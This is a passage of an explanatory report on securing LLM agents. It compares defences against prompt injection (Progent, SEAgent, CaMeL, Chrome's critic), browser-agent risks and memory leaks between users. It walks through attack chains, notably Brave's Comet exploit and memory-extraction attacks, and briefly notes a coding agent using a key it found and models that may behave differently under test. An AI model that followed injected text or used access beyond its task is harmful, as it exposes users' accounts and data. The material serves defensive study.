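The checking program can catch this kind of substitution if it tracks the source of each value. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of defences, groups such methods under information flow control. One of them is FIDES, which *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) summarises. FIDES labels data for integrity (how far to trust it) and confidentiality (who may see it), and the labels stay with the data as the agent works.

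The invoicing company could then write two rules. An account number must come from the ticketing system's own record, and a draft may contain only data that the ticket's sender is allowed to read.

| Proposed call | What the labels show | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `get_invoices` for account 2719 | The number came from the ticketing system's record | Allowed |
| `get_invoices` for account 3105 | The quarantined model found the number in the customer's message | Refused |
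| Save a draft with account 2719's invoices on ticket 5512 | The sender may read these invoices | Allowed |

The rules work here because the company has a trusted record of who sent the ticket. In the smart home, the owner wanted the agent to take the ID from a message, so her daughter's real ID would have the same untrusted label as the attacker's. A rule that blocked the attack would also block the legitimate request. A company that receives a new supplier's bank details by email has the same problem, so a person would have to confirm the details through a separate channel.

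Planning in advance also rules out some useful work. If Dana only says "deal with ticket 5512", the privileged model can't plan, because it doesn't know what the customer wants. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes letting the quarantined model send back information in a few approved data types. The support agent's quarantined model could return one of five fixed categories, such as "billing query" or "change of address". An attacker might cause it to return the wrong category, but couldn't use the reply to send new instructions.

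*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026), from a research lab at the security company Trend Micro, tests how much separation contributes by itself. Cheng and Tsao took 649 attacks that had succeeded against a single agent and ran them against a pair, in which one agent read the untrusted text and the other acted. Only two attacks (0.31%) still succeeded. Keeping a single agent but giving it the text in a rigid format let 14.18% through, and the two measures together stopped all of them. The results support privilege separation, but they don't measure how the pair would do against attacks written for it.

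### Progent: rules about tool names and arguments

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent around its two models, and Shi and colleagues say it also reduces the agent's usefulness. Their design, Progent, leaves the agent largely unchanged and checks each call before it reaches the tool. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For ticket 5512, the rules could allow `get_invoices` only for account 2719 and `save_draft` only on that ticket. Progent refuses any call that no rule allows, and rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it. After a refusal, the agent receives an explanation and can continue with the rest of the task.

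A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside content. The rules may have to change later. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The tasks are to summarize recent messages and post the summary to Slack, so the agent needs two more tools for reading and one for posting. One of those messages contains an attack that tries to make the agent forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The legitimate request for more access and the malicious one both come from emails.

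Progent lets the model propose new rules, then uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions, to compare them with the old ones. The new rules take effect automatically only if they allow no calls that the old rules didn't, so a manipulated model can't add permissions unnoticed. For example, a rule limiting Slack messages to one recipient would take effect automatically, but adding a tool that sends email would need approval.

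The solver doesn't check whether a narrower rule is the right one. Suppose the initial rules allow the support agent to fetch any account's invoices, and the model later narrows this to account 3105 because of a number in the ticket. The solver would accept the change, since it removes permissions. The company still needs a fixed rule that ties the account number to the ticketing record. Progent supports fixed rules that apply to every task and that the model can't override.

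Progent checks only the calls that pass through it. Companies can run it as a separate server in front of an existing agent, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up misses tools built into the agent. A coding agent that can run its own commands and finds a key in a file, as one did at PocketOS, might use that key without Progent checking the call. Progent's rules also depend on reading each call's arguments, so they fit poorly with browser agents, which often act by clicking a point on the screen.

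### SEAgent: rules about the route information took

Under mandatory access control, the system applies its rules to every program, whatever that program's own settings. Ji and colleagues apply this to agents in their SEAgent framework. Before the agent runs, someone labels each tool with what it acts on, what kind of action it takes, how sensitive that action is, and whether its output is trustworthy or personal. During each request, SEAgent builds a graph of which tools, databases and agents have passed information to one another.

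The rules then check the graph for dangerous paths. One rule blocks a call that changes something of moderate or high sensitivity if unfiltered outside content came earlier on the path. Another stops the agent from sending email after it has read sensitive personal data.

For the support agent, the ticket would count as unfiltered outside content. If the company rates saving a draft as low in sensitivity, that call goes ahead, but a call to issue a credit fails even if the customer is owed the money, because the rule depends only on the agent having read the ticket first. This makes the rule hard to get around, but the agent can't finish one of the most common jobs in customer support without an exception.

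When a call matches no rule, SEAgent allows it and Progent refuses it. If the invoicing company adds a new tool and forgets to write rules for it, SEAgent may let a manipulated agent use it freely, whereas under Progent, staff will soon complain that the tool doesn't work. Refusing by default is safer for tools that can change customer data, because people notice the missing rules.

### Results on AgentDojo

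AgentDojo is a benchmark that simulates an assistant working with bank accounts, Slack, travel bookings, and email and files. It hides attacks in the information the agent reads, and researchers measure the share that succeed. Ji and colleagues also tested IsolateGPT, an earlier design that runs each tool in its own compartment.

| Design | Model behind the agent | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it |
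|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Progent | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| IsolateGPT | Same agent as in the SEAgent test | 39.14% | 0.82% |
| SEAgent | Same agent as in the IsolateGPT test | 39.14% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that agents with Progent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, with at most a marginal drop on some models. Most of the protection came from the initial rules, which cut the success rate of attacks against GPT-4o to 2.5% even when Progent never updated them. Attacks aimed at the model that writes the rules raised the success rate only slightly.

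The 1.0% rate comes from a test in which Progent automatically approved every request for more access, so the solver blocked nothing. The test was intended as a worst case. The low rate is encouraging because it shows that the model writing the rules seldom requested the access an attacker wanted, but it isn't the guarantee the design is meant to provide, which depends on someone refusing bad requests.

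Shi and colleagues also left out two of the benchmark's attacks, which steer the agent towards a different but genuine hotel. They argue that Progent isn't meant to stop attacks that stay within the access a task needs. That limit is fair, but companies should expect such attacks. An attacker could write a ticket that gets the support agent to offer a full refund when the company would normally offer a credit, without the agent making a forbidden call.

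SEAgent's 0% is harder to interpret because Ji and colleagues measured ordinary tasks on other benchmarks. A rule that refuses every sensitive change after the agent reads outside content will stop many attacks, but it will also stop any legitimate task that starts from an email. Their main test of ordinary work was API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks. In a version that gave the agent each task as a single request, SEAgent wrongly refused two tasks, or 5.13% of those needing three or more tools. The share of correct tool calls was slightly higher than the unprotected agent's on some tasks and lower on others. In another version, with SEAgent's memory component switched on, the average share fell from 72.97% to 68.29%.

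The checks themselves add little delay. In two multi-agent tests, SEAgent's decisions took an average of 0.006 seconds or less. The memory component takes longer because it needs extra model calls. On API-Bank, it raised the time for a one-tool task from 1.83 to 5.79 seconds and the amount of text the model processed by about 35%. In longer conversations, it reduced that amount by about a third because the agent no longer had to reread everything. Progent also makes extra model calls to decide whether the rules need changing and to write the new ones.

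### Who writes the rules, and what they wrongly refuse

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its rules, and people make mistakes writing them by hand. Shi and colleagues accept that nobody could write a set for every request, so they have a model write the rules. They also concede that a vague request can lead to rules that are too broad, and the solver can't detect this because it only compares new rules with old ones.

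On another benchmark, ASB, Progent with model-written rules let 3.9% of attacks through, mostly because the attacker's tools had names and descriptions very similar to those of genuine tools. Hand-written rules cut this to zero, since a person who knows which tools are genuine can list them. A company should therefore write the few rules that never change, such as a ceiling on refunds, and let the model write the rules specific to each task.

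SEAgent needs fewer rules but relies on accurate labels. Ji and colleagues had a model draft the labels and people correct them. They argue that fixed labels are an advantage in high-risk systems because an auditor can predict what SEAgent will do. However, they suggest that labels that change during use could be more precise.

In both wrongly refused tasks, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia, which was labelled untrusted, before trying to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues say that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent the refusals. That is true, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the change would also let an attacker's edit reach the health records. A better exception would allow only the appointment booking and keep Wikipedia labelled untrusted.

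IsolateGPT refused 18.31% of the legitimate API-Bank tasks that needed two tools. A support team that had that many tasks refused would probably ask to have the check removed or, as OpenAI warns, turn to tools with less oversight.

### Approval fatigue

When a rule is too strict, systems usually ask a person to approve the action, and people tend to say yes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but it fits Supabase's warning that people tire of approving.

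Progent reduces the number of approval prompts. On AgentDojo, only 6% of rule updates needed approval, since the rest removed permissions. If the same share held for the invoicing company, with 500 tickets a day and four updates per ticket, its staff would see 120 requests a day, or six each for a team of 20. That seems manageable, especially if each request names the tool and the account. With human review, successful attacks on AgentDojo fell to zero, but this result assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness who always rejects a malicious recipient.

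When a SEAgent rule requires a user's decision, the user can block the call, allow it once or always allow that pattern. The last option is riskier because it adds a permanent rule that takes priority over the other rules. An employee who clicks it just to clear a prompt has changed the security policy, so a company should reserve that option for administrators.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a different approach called elastic least privilege. An agent starts with little access and can borrow more within limits set by its owner. Each loan expires and uses up part of a budget, and the agent can see how much it will use before choosing a tool. When the budget runs out, the owner receives one combined request instead of a stream of prompts. Loans use more of the budget as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of permissions. The amount is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is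 the share of the combination the agent already has. For a combination of three permissions, the multiplier is 1.5 when the agent has one and 3 when it has two. The system always refuses the permission that would complete the combination.

The proposal is untested, and the researchers list how to build it as an open question. They also acknowledge that an agent has no natural reason to save its budget. The experiment with labels on tools suggests that agents respond to visible costs, but not reliably, so the strict limits would matter more than the prices.

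### Harmful combinations of permitted calls

Checking one call at a time misses harm that builds up over many calls. If the rules let the support agent issue a refund of up to $40 on any ticket, an attacker with 300 accounts could collect $12,000 without breaking a rule. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation, name the lack of limits on accumulated actions as one of the two main remaining gaps. A company can close part of this gap with a counter in the payment system that, for example, stops all automatic refunds at $1,000 a day until somebody reviews them.

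SEAgent uses paths to catch some harmful sequences, such as reading private data and then emailing it. But it starts a new graph for each request, so 300 tickets would produce 300 separate graphs, none of which looks unusual. When an agent recalls information from a past request, SEAgent restores the earlier links. Otherwise, an attacker could plant an instruction in one request and have the agent act on it in the next.

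The elastic proposal forbids any session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to communicate outside or change something. This is close to Willison's "lethal trifecta". A permission still counts after it expires, because the text that the agent read with it remains in the model's context. Applied strictly, the rule would stop even Dana's support agent, which reads a stranger's ticket, opens a customer's account and saves a draft. The company could reasonably decide that an unsent draft doesn't count as a change, since Dana has to send it. This holds only if nothing else reads the drafts automatically.

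### Permissions spread over several agents

Ji and colleagues demonstrated the confused deputy problem with two agents, a search agent from an outside supplier and an agent that controlled a household's smart lock. The search agent had no access to the lock, but it asked the lock agent to open the front door, and the lock agent did. When SEAgent was running, it refused the call because the request had started with an untrusted agent. This evidence is a case study, because the researchers found no large benchmark for such attacks.

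In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) tries to find these connections before deployment. His method links two agents if they can communicate directly or if one can write to something that the other reads. It then measures how far apart their permissions are in the company's structure. The distance between two resources is *F* × 2^−(2*D*+1), where *D* is the depth of the lowest part of the organisation that contains both, and *F* is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2.

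Suppose the support agent writes notes on tickets, and a refund agent in the finance department reads those notes and the payment records. Tickets and payment records share only the company, where *D* is 0, so with a sensitivity factor of 1.5 the distance between them is 0.75. Two resources in the same department, where *D* is 1, would be about 0.19 apart. If the company sets its threshold at 0.5, the method connects the support agent to the refund agent and treats it as though it could issue refunds. A reviewer who looked at the support agent alone would see only permission to write notes.

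Parisel presents this as a supplement to checks on each call and supports it with a worked example, not a trial in a company. The method detects possible influence, not actual influence, and because most agents in a support department share a ticketing system, it could flag many harmless pairs. The company can raise the threshold to shorten the list, but it may then miss the connection between tickets and refunds. Where that connection is necessary, the refund agent should take the amount and the account from the payment records, so that a note on a ticket can prompt a refund but can't determine who receives it.

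## Browser agents that act inside an employee's logged-in accounts

The checks in the previous section work on calls to tools that have names and defined arguments. A browser agent mostly reads web pages, clicks, types and moves between sites instead of calling such tools, so it can use any service its user can open in a browser. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are browsers built around an agent, while Google and Anthropic have added agents to Chrome.

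### Every open session at once

When Dana signs in to a website, the site gives her browser a session cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends with each later request to show that she has already signed in. The cookie is a credential, and her browser may hold one each for her mail, the customer database, the payroll system and her own bank. A connector usually holds a credential for one service, but an agent running in Dana's browser can use all of hers.

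A logged-in session also doesn't limit which actions the agent can take, and a website usually can't distinguish the agent's clicks from Dana's. The agent can therefore do anything she can do there, including changing her security settings. In ITPro's *Are AI browsers a golden opportunity for business*, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, warns of a similar risk when employees also connect an AI browser to Gmail or Google Drive. He says attackers could then copy emails or set up forwarding without stealing a password, because the agent already has access.

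Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a page on one site from reading data on another. If Dana opens a malicious page while signed in to her mail, a script on that page can't read her inbox. But the policy doesn't restrict users, and a browser agent acts as the user. It can read the malicious page, then open the mail site and read the inbox on the screen. If text on the malicious page caused it to do this, the attacker has reached data on another site without violating the policy.

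University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with agents in early 2026. In four of them, a prompt injection on one page could make the agent read data from other sites, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026). The title fairly describes a browser that relies on the model alone for protection, but it is less accurate for one that limits which sites the agent can reach, as Google's design for Chrome does.

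### Brave's attack on Comet

*Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib, August 2025) showed that a Reddit comment could let an attacker take over a Comet user's Perplexity account. The user only had to open the page and click a button to summarise it. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was building its own agent, but their report is detailed enough to trace the data from site to site.

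| Site | What the agent did | What allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Read the attacker's comment while summarising the page | The comment was part of the page |
| Perplexity | Copied the user's email address and requested a one-time login code | The user's Perplexity session, and a login page that sends codes by email |
| Gmail | Read the code | The user's Gmail session |
| Reddit | Posted the address and the code as a reply to the attacker | The user's Reddit session |

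The user's request required only the reading shown in the first row. Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's instructions, and the agent could use the user's other logged-in sessions even when the task was only to write a summary.

The login code didn't protect the account from somebody who knew only the email address, because the agent could read the mailbox that received the code. Many services send login codes and password resets by email, so an agent with access to a mailbox can often get into accounts where the user isn't signed in.

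Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and made a first fix, which Brave found incomplete the next day. By 13 August, Brave's tests suggested that Perplexity had fixed the flaw, and Brave published the details on 20 August. Further tests then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again.

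Fixes for prompt injection are often hard to verify. A programmer who fixes an ordinary bug can usually find the faulty line and check that the new one works. With a language model, a test shows only that the attacks somebody tried have stopped working, and a differently worded attack may still succeed.

*Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a later post about Brave's research, describes several disclosures beyond the Comet one and concludes that prompt injection is a problem for the whole industry. It adds that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. But *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the security company LayerX tricked AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, into leaking credentials.

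Attackers can target browser agents through extensions, the small add-on programs that users install in a browser, as well as through web pages. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an attack in which a malicious extension could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. Inspecting web pages for hostile text may do little against this attack, so a company also has to control which extensions its employees install.

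### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

In December 2025, Gartner analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts advised companies to block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future (TechNewsWorld, *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*). Their reasons include prompt injection, phishing sites that trick the agent into giving up credentials, and mistakes such as booking the wrong flight (Infosecurity Magazine, *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*). They also expect some employees to have the agent complete their security training.

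AI browsers can also expose company data without an attack, because they send what they read to the supplier's servers. An employee who asks for a summary may be sending customer records out of the company. In Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, Xu says that many of these browsers keep usage data by default. He also cites a critical flaw that researchers found in Atlas days after its launch, which could have let attackers into users' accounts.

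Xu suggests that a company running a trial choose employees who understand AI well, give them low-risk tasks with no sensitive data, and tell them to watch the agent and stop it if it behaves oddly. He prefers suppliers that the company already trusts, such as Microsoft for a company that keeps its documents in Microsoft 365. Using a trusted supplier reduces the worry about where data goes, but it doesn't protect the agent from a hostile web page.

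Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls a blanket ban on AI browsers futile because employees already use them throughout their companies. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, a security training company, told Infosecurity Magazine that such bans rarely last and that companies should instead assess the AI service behind each browser.

The critics have a point about enforcement, since Delinea's survey of employees suggests that many already get around approval rules for AI. A company can block Comet and Atlas as separate programs, but an agent inside Chrome or Edge comes with a browser employees already have, so the company must find the feature and switch it off. These enforcement problems don't make the agents safer, though. An assessment of the kind Malik recommends could show that a supplier handles data well, but the agent could still obey instructions in a stranger's comment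 and access the user's mailbox.

Gartner kept its position into 2026. Xu wrote the Computer Weekly article in January, and *企業がAIブラウザを当面禁止すべき理由* (Xu, 2026), a Japanese translation published on 20 February, gives the same advice. Gartner also expects the adoption of secure enterprise browsers, which a company's IT staff manage centrally, to grow from 10% to 25% by 2028, according to Google's *Complimentary 2026 Gartner® Market Guide for Secure Enterprise Browsers*. That forecast is consistent with the advice, because a managed browser is useful with or without an agent. Large employers seldom publish their rules on browsers, so it's hard to tell how many followed the advice or have since relaxed it.

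### Chrome's limits on sites and actions

Google published its design for Chrome's agent in the same month as Gartner's warning. The design combines limits that the browser enforces with decisions that AI models make (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*).

A planning model reads the pages and proposes each action. Google accepts that hostile text may mislead this model, so a second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews every proposal and rejects any that doesn't serve the user's request. The critic receives a short description of the action but none of the page's unfiltered content, so an attacker can't write to it directly. This design borrows from CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted text. After repeated rejections, the planner can return control to the user.

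The design also gives each task a list of read-only sites and a list of read-writable sites, on which the agent may also act. Chrome doesn't show the model anything from other sites, including adverts embedded in a permitted page. The planner can't add a site by itself, because a separate gating function, which also never sees untrusted web content, decides whether the site is relevant to the task. Chrome also refuses web addresses that the model has composed unless they are known and public, since an agent could leak private data by writing it into an address.

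These limits should stop Brave's attack at several points. A request to summarise a Reddit page would put Reddit on the read-only list. Perplexity and Gmail have nothing to do with the summary, so the gating function should refuse access to both. Even if the agent obtained the login code some other way, it couldn't post a reply on Reddit, which it may only read.

The browser enforces the lists reliably, but an AI model, a variant of the critic, decides what goes on them. It judges whether each new site is relevant, and it can be wrong, particularly when the user's request is vague. If Dana asks the agent to "sort out the Henderson complaint", almost any of the company's systems might be relevant. Google's first version also tracked only the read-writable list, so it did not distinguish sites the agent may only read from sites where it may act.

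Limits on sites are also coarse. If Dana asks the agent to tidy her inbox, her mail site has to be on the read-writable list, and the inbox contains messages from strangers. A hostile email could include instructions to forward her other messages, which the agent could do without leaving the site. GitLab has the same problem because a private project and a public comment can be on one site. A list of sites can't express the rule from the first section that an agent may comment on one issue and touch nothing else.

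Chrome's agent needs the user's permission before it opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services. It also needs permission before it signs in with a saved password, which the model never sees. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" for confirmation before purchases, payments and messages. This safeguard is weaker because it depends partly on a model recognising the action.

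Asking the user to confirm an action works best against the last step of an attack. A Comet user who had to approve a public Reddit reply containing a login code would probably have refused. But approval can't undo what the agent has already read, as OpenAI's guide notes. Confirmation prompts should cover only the few actions that matter, because people tire of them.

### Separate profiles, site lists and remote browsers

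Chaikin and Sahib question whether a browser needs access to a user's email to summarise Reddit discussions. They recommend separating agent browsing from ordinary browsing so that users don't enter the more powerful mode by accident.

The strictest setup runs the agent logged out of every account. A hostile page can still mislead the agent, for example with false prices, but can't use it to read the employee's mail. This setup is enough for a lot of research, such as comparing suppliers and checking public documentation, but not for tasks that require logging in.

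A company can give the agent its own browser profile, with separate cookies. Suppose an employee's ordinary profile is signed in to 14 services, and the agent's profile is signed in only to a delivery company's website, where it checks parcels. A hostile page could then reach one service through the agent instead of 14. The company can also ask the delivery company for a second login that can view parcels but not redirect them, which limits the agent's access as a scope would.

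Separate profiles tend to lose their value because each new task may need one more login. After a few months, the agent's profile may hold much the same logins as Dana's. A company can prevent this by clearing the profile after every task, but employees then have to sign in again each time.

A secure enterprise browser can enforce these choices centrally. TechTarget's *Evaluating secure enterprise browsers vs. security plugins* lists rules on which sites users may open, stronger isolation between tabs, separation of personal and work browsing, and strict control of extensions. Extension control would help against attacks like BragJack. The disadvantages include cost, and some websites and existing workflows may break.

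An allow-list, which blocks every site not on it, is the strictest of the site rules. It keeps the agent away from pages that attackers own, but attackers can also put text on sites the company trusts, as with the Reddit comment. Another example is HashJack, an attack disclosed by Cato Networks in November 2025, which hides text in the address of a genuine website. An allow-list is more reliable at preventing data from leaving, provided it excludes sites where the agent could post something for outsiders to read. It may even have to exclude the company's own support system, since customers see the replies.

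A company can also run the agent's browser on a remote server and delete the environment afterwards. This protects the employee's computer and any stray keys on it, like the one the agent found at PocketOS. But if Dana signs in to the customer database inside the remote browser, a hostile page can misuse that session just as it could on her laptop. Remote browsers therefore need the same login restrictions as local ones.

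### How often attacks succeed

Parker says Google continuously measures how many attacks succeed against Chrome's agent but doesn't publish a rate. Anthropic publishes prompt injection tests of different kinds of agent in its models' system cards and covers its Chrome extension in a separate post. The table combines Anthropic's figures for the extension with figures from three 2026 system cards. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported those for Opus 5.

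| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Chrome extension, with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment | 8.0% of attempts without safeguards, 1.4% with the newest ones |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Agent that operates a computer through its screen | Without safeguards, 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th; with safeguards, 57.1% by the 200th |
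| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, with professional attackers in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training | About 31% before safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Browser agent in 129 scenarios | 0% |

The rows don't form a trend because the tests differ. The first gives the success rate per attempt, while the 78.6% in the second is the chance that at least one of 200 attempts works. Human attackers may also find weaknesses that an automated attacker misses, so the increase from 8.0% to 31% doesn't show that the newer model was easier to fool.

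The safeguards around the model matter as much as the model. In Anthropic's tests of its extension, the newest safeguards cut the rate for Sonnet 4, an older model, from 13.8% to 2.0%, below the rate for Opus 4.5 without them. A company that uses a Claude model in another supplier's browser may therefore not get Anthropic's results.

The 0% for Opus 5 is a real improvement, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model improved more on prompt injection than on anything else in the company's agent safety tests. But The Decoder's headline overstates the evidence. Even in a random sample of 129 attacks, no successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and these scenarios aren't a random sample of the attacks companies will face, since real attackers will look for whatever the testers missed. Anthropic is also reporting on its own product. The Decoder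 notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

*Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how Google tests Chrome's agent. The company's engineers worry that a model may behave differently if it suspects a test, so they let the agent visit what look like real web addresses and secretly send it to thousands of simulated websites.

A benchmark by the security company Gray Swan compares models from different suppliers, although it covers agents in general, not just browser agents. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts is 2.0% against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark (the best model from another company) and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A company's choice of model can therefore change its risk roughly tenfold.

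### What a 1% success rate means

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 (1 − 0.99^100), and over 99% after 500.

Real attempts aren't fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier Gray Swan test in which a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. (The match with the 63% above is a coincidence.) This is probably because the model resists some kinds of attack almost every time, however often the attacker tries, and fails quickly against others. The simple calculation can therefore overstate the danger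 from one persistent attacker, especially over many attempts.

For a whole company, the average number of successful attacks is more useful, and calculating it doesn't require assuming that attempts are independent. Suppose a hostile comment appears on a popular review site and the company's browser agents read it 1,000 times in a month. At a success rate of 1%, the attack would succeed about 10 times. At 0.2%, the rate for a single attempt against Opus 5 on the general benchmark, it would succeed about twice. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agents could reach. If they used logged-out browsers, the result might be two misleading summaries, but if they used employees' ordinary browsers, attackers could steal the email in two mailboxes.

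### Clicks have no fixed meaning

The designs in the previous section can refuse a refund above $40 because the tool call includes the type of action and the amount. A browser agent's action may be only a click at a certain point on the screen, which might be a "Save draft" button today and "Send" after the website changes its layout. Pressing Enter might start a new line in one box and submit a payment in another. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to write security rules about clicks and keystrokes.

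A list of allowed sites can't give a browser agent narrow permissions within a site. ceLLMate, a proposed system, would come close to doing so by checking the requests that the browser sends to the website. For example, when an agent posts a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, the browser sends GitLab a request to post it, whatever the agent did on the screen. A rule can allow that request and block requests that change the project's settings.

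This approach depends on the website's developers, who have to describe what each web request does. A company could do this for its own systems, but it can't make an outside supplier cooperate. Somebody also has to turn each employee's request into rules about web traffic, and Christodorescu and colleagues list automating this step as an open problem. Chrome's critic doesn't need the developers' descriptions because a model judges the action, but the model can make mistakes.

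### When to use an official interface

Many services offer an official interface for programs, either directly or through an MCP connector. It usually takes more work to set up than a browser agent, which can start on any website immediately. A company should still use the official interface when the agent changes records, moves money or sends messages, because rules about names and amounts are most valuable for these actions. It should also use it for any task that runs every day, since each run is another chance for an attack.

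At the invoicing company, Dana's agent should look up payments through a connector with a read-only scope instead of opening the payment company's website in her browser. The connector can return one customer's payments and nothing else, while her website session may also allow refunds and changes to bank details.

An official API sometimes gives an agent broader access than a browser login would, because some services offer a single scope that covers nearly everything. If the delivery company's only API key can redirect any parcel, a browser agent with a view-only login is safer. A browser is also the only option for old systems and small suppliers that have no API. For these, the agent should have its own browser profile, signed in to that one service under an account with as few rights as the supplier will allow.

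## Persistent memory over restricted data

Unlike a browser agent's profile, which a company can clear after every task, persistent memory is meant to carry information between sessions so that employees don't have to explain the same project repeatedly. But information from a restricted file can then outlast the session that had permission to open it and reach people who lack that permission.

### How agents write and read memory

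The program around the model usually writes to memory. During or after a task, it has a model pick out what is worth keeping and saves the result. Some agents save the user's request and the agent's solution as a pair for each task. Others save short statements about the user. *MemPoison* (2026) describes shared assistants in workplace chat services such as Slack that extract facts from a group's conversation and put them in one store for the whole group.

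The simplest way to read memory is to put all of a user's notes in front of each new conversation. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, write that this has become popular as models have become able to handle longer texts. Agents with larger stores search them instead. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) gives the search as a formula. For a new request *q* and a memory *M* that holds past requests *qᵢ* and their solutions *sᵢ*, the agent retrieves

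*E*(*q*, *M*) = {(*qᵢ*, *sᵢ*) | *f*(*q*, *qᵢ*) is among the *k* highest scores}

Here *f* measures how similar two requests are, and *k* is a small number, such as three or four. The program adds these records to the text the model reads, as examples to follow. If the task succeeds, the program may save it as a new record.

The retrieval formula does not account for who is asking or who wrote the record. Unless a developer adds an ownership rule, the agent will retrieve a record written by the user's colleague whenever it resembles the new request.

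A document store keeps an access list for each file and checks it when somebody opens the file. When an agent saves a summary of the file as a note in its memory, the note is new text in a different store, and the access list isn't copied with it. Searching the notes for copied passages wouldn't fix this, because the model has reworded them, and one note may draw on several files with different access lists.

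### A note about salaries

Martin manages the support team at the invoicing company, and Tom works for him. In early March, Martin asks the company's assistant to help him plan pay rises. The assistant acts with Martin's delegated access, so it can open the salary review, which only Martin and the HR team may read. Afterwards it saves a note that the team's rises will average 3%, Dana's salary will go up to $58,000, and Tom's will stay at $51,000 until his response times improve. Two weeks later, Tom asks the same assistant to help him prepare for a meeting about his pay.

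| Step | Result | Access check |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant opens the salary review for Martin | The document store returns it | Martin is on the file's list |
| The assistant saves its note | The memory store accepts it | None |
| The assistant searches its memory for Tom | The note comes back, because it is about pay in the support team | None |
| The assistant tries to open the salary review for Tom | The document store refuses | Tom isn't on the file's list |
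| The assistant answers Tom | The answer draws on the note, including Dana's salary | None |

Tom asked a reasonable question, and delegated access worked correctly both times. The document store's log records a refusal, so an investigator who checked only that log would conclude that the salaries had stayed private.

### Extracting other users' records

A curious or hostile colleague could go further than Tom and search the memory on purpose. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* tested this on two GPT-4o agents, one that answers clinicians' questions about health records and one that shops online, each with 200 stored records. The researchers posed as an ordinary user with only general knowledge of what the agent does, and sent 30 requests designed to make it return the past requests it had just retrieved from memory.

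The 30 attack requests recovered 50 of the 200 stored requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. The search had retrieved 55 different records into the health agent's context and 27 into the shopping agent's, so the models output nearly everything it retrieved. The main limit on recovery was that similar attack requests kept retrieving the same records.

A larger memory leaked more records but a smaller share of them. The health agent leaked 31 requests when it stored 50 and 59 when it stored 500. It matched requests by their spelling. With 200 records stored, switching it to one method of comparing meaning reduced the number recovered from 50 to 20. This reduction is a side effect of the search method rather than a defence, since leaking 20 questions from clinicians about patients would still be serious.

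The attacker in this experiment is realistic, because anyone who can message the agent could try the attack. The memory setup is less realistic, because it pooled all users' records without separating them, which a careful company would not allow. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments called MemLeak that traced leaks between users to this kind of pooled search. Splitting the store, filtering by owner, and checking the owner of each returned record each blocked the leak, although the users were synthetic.

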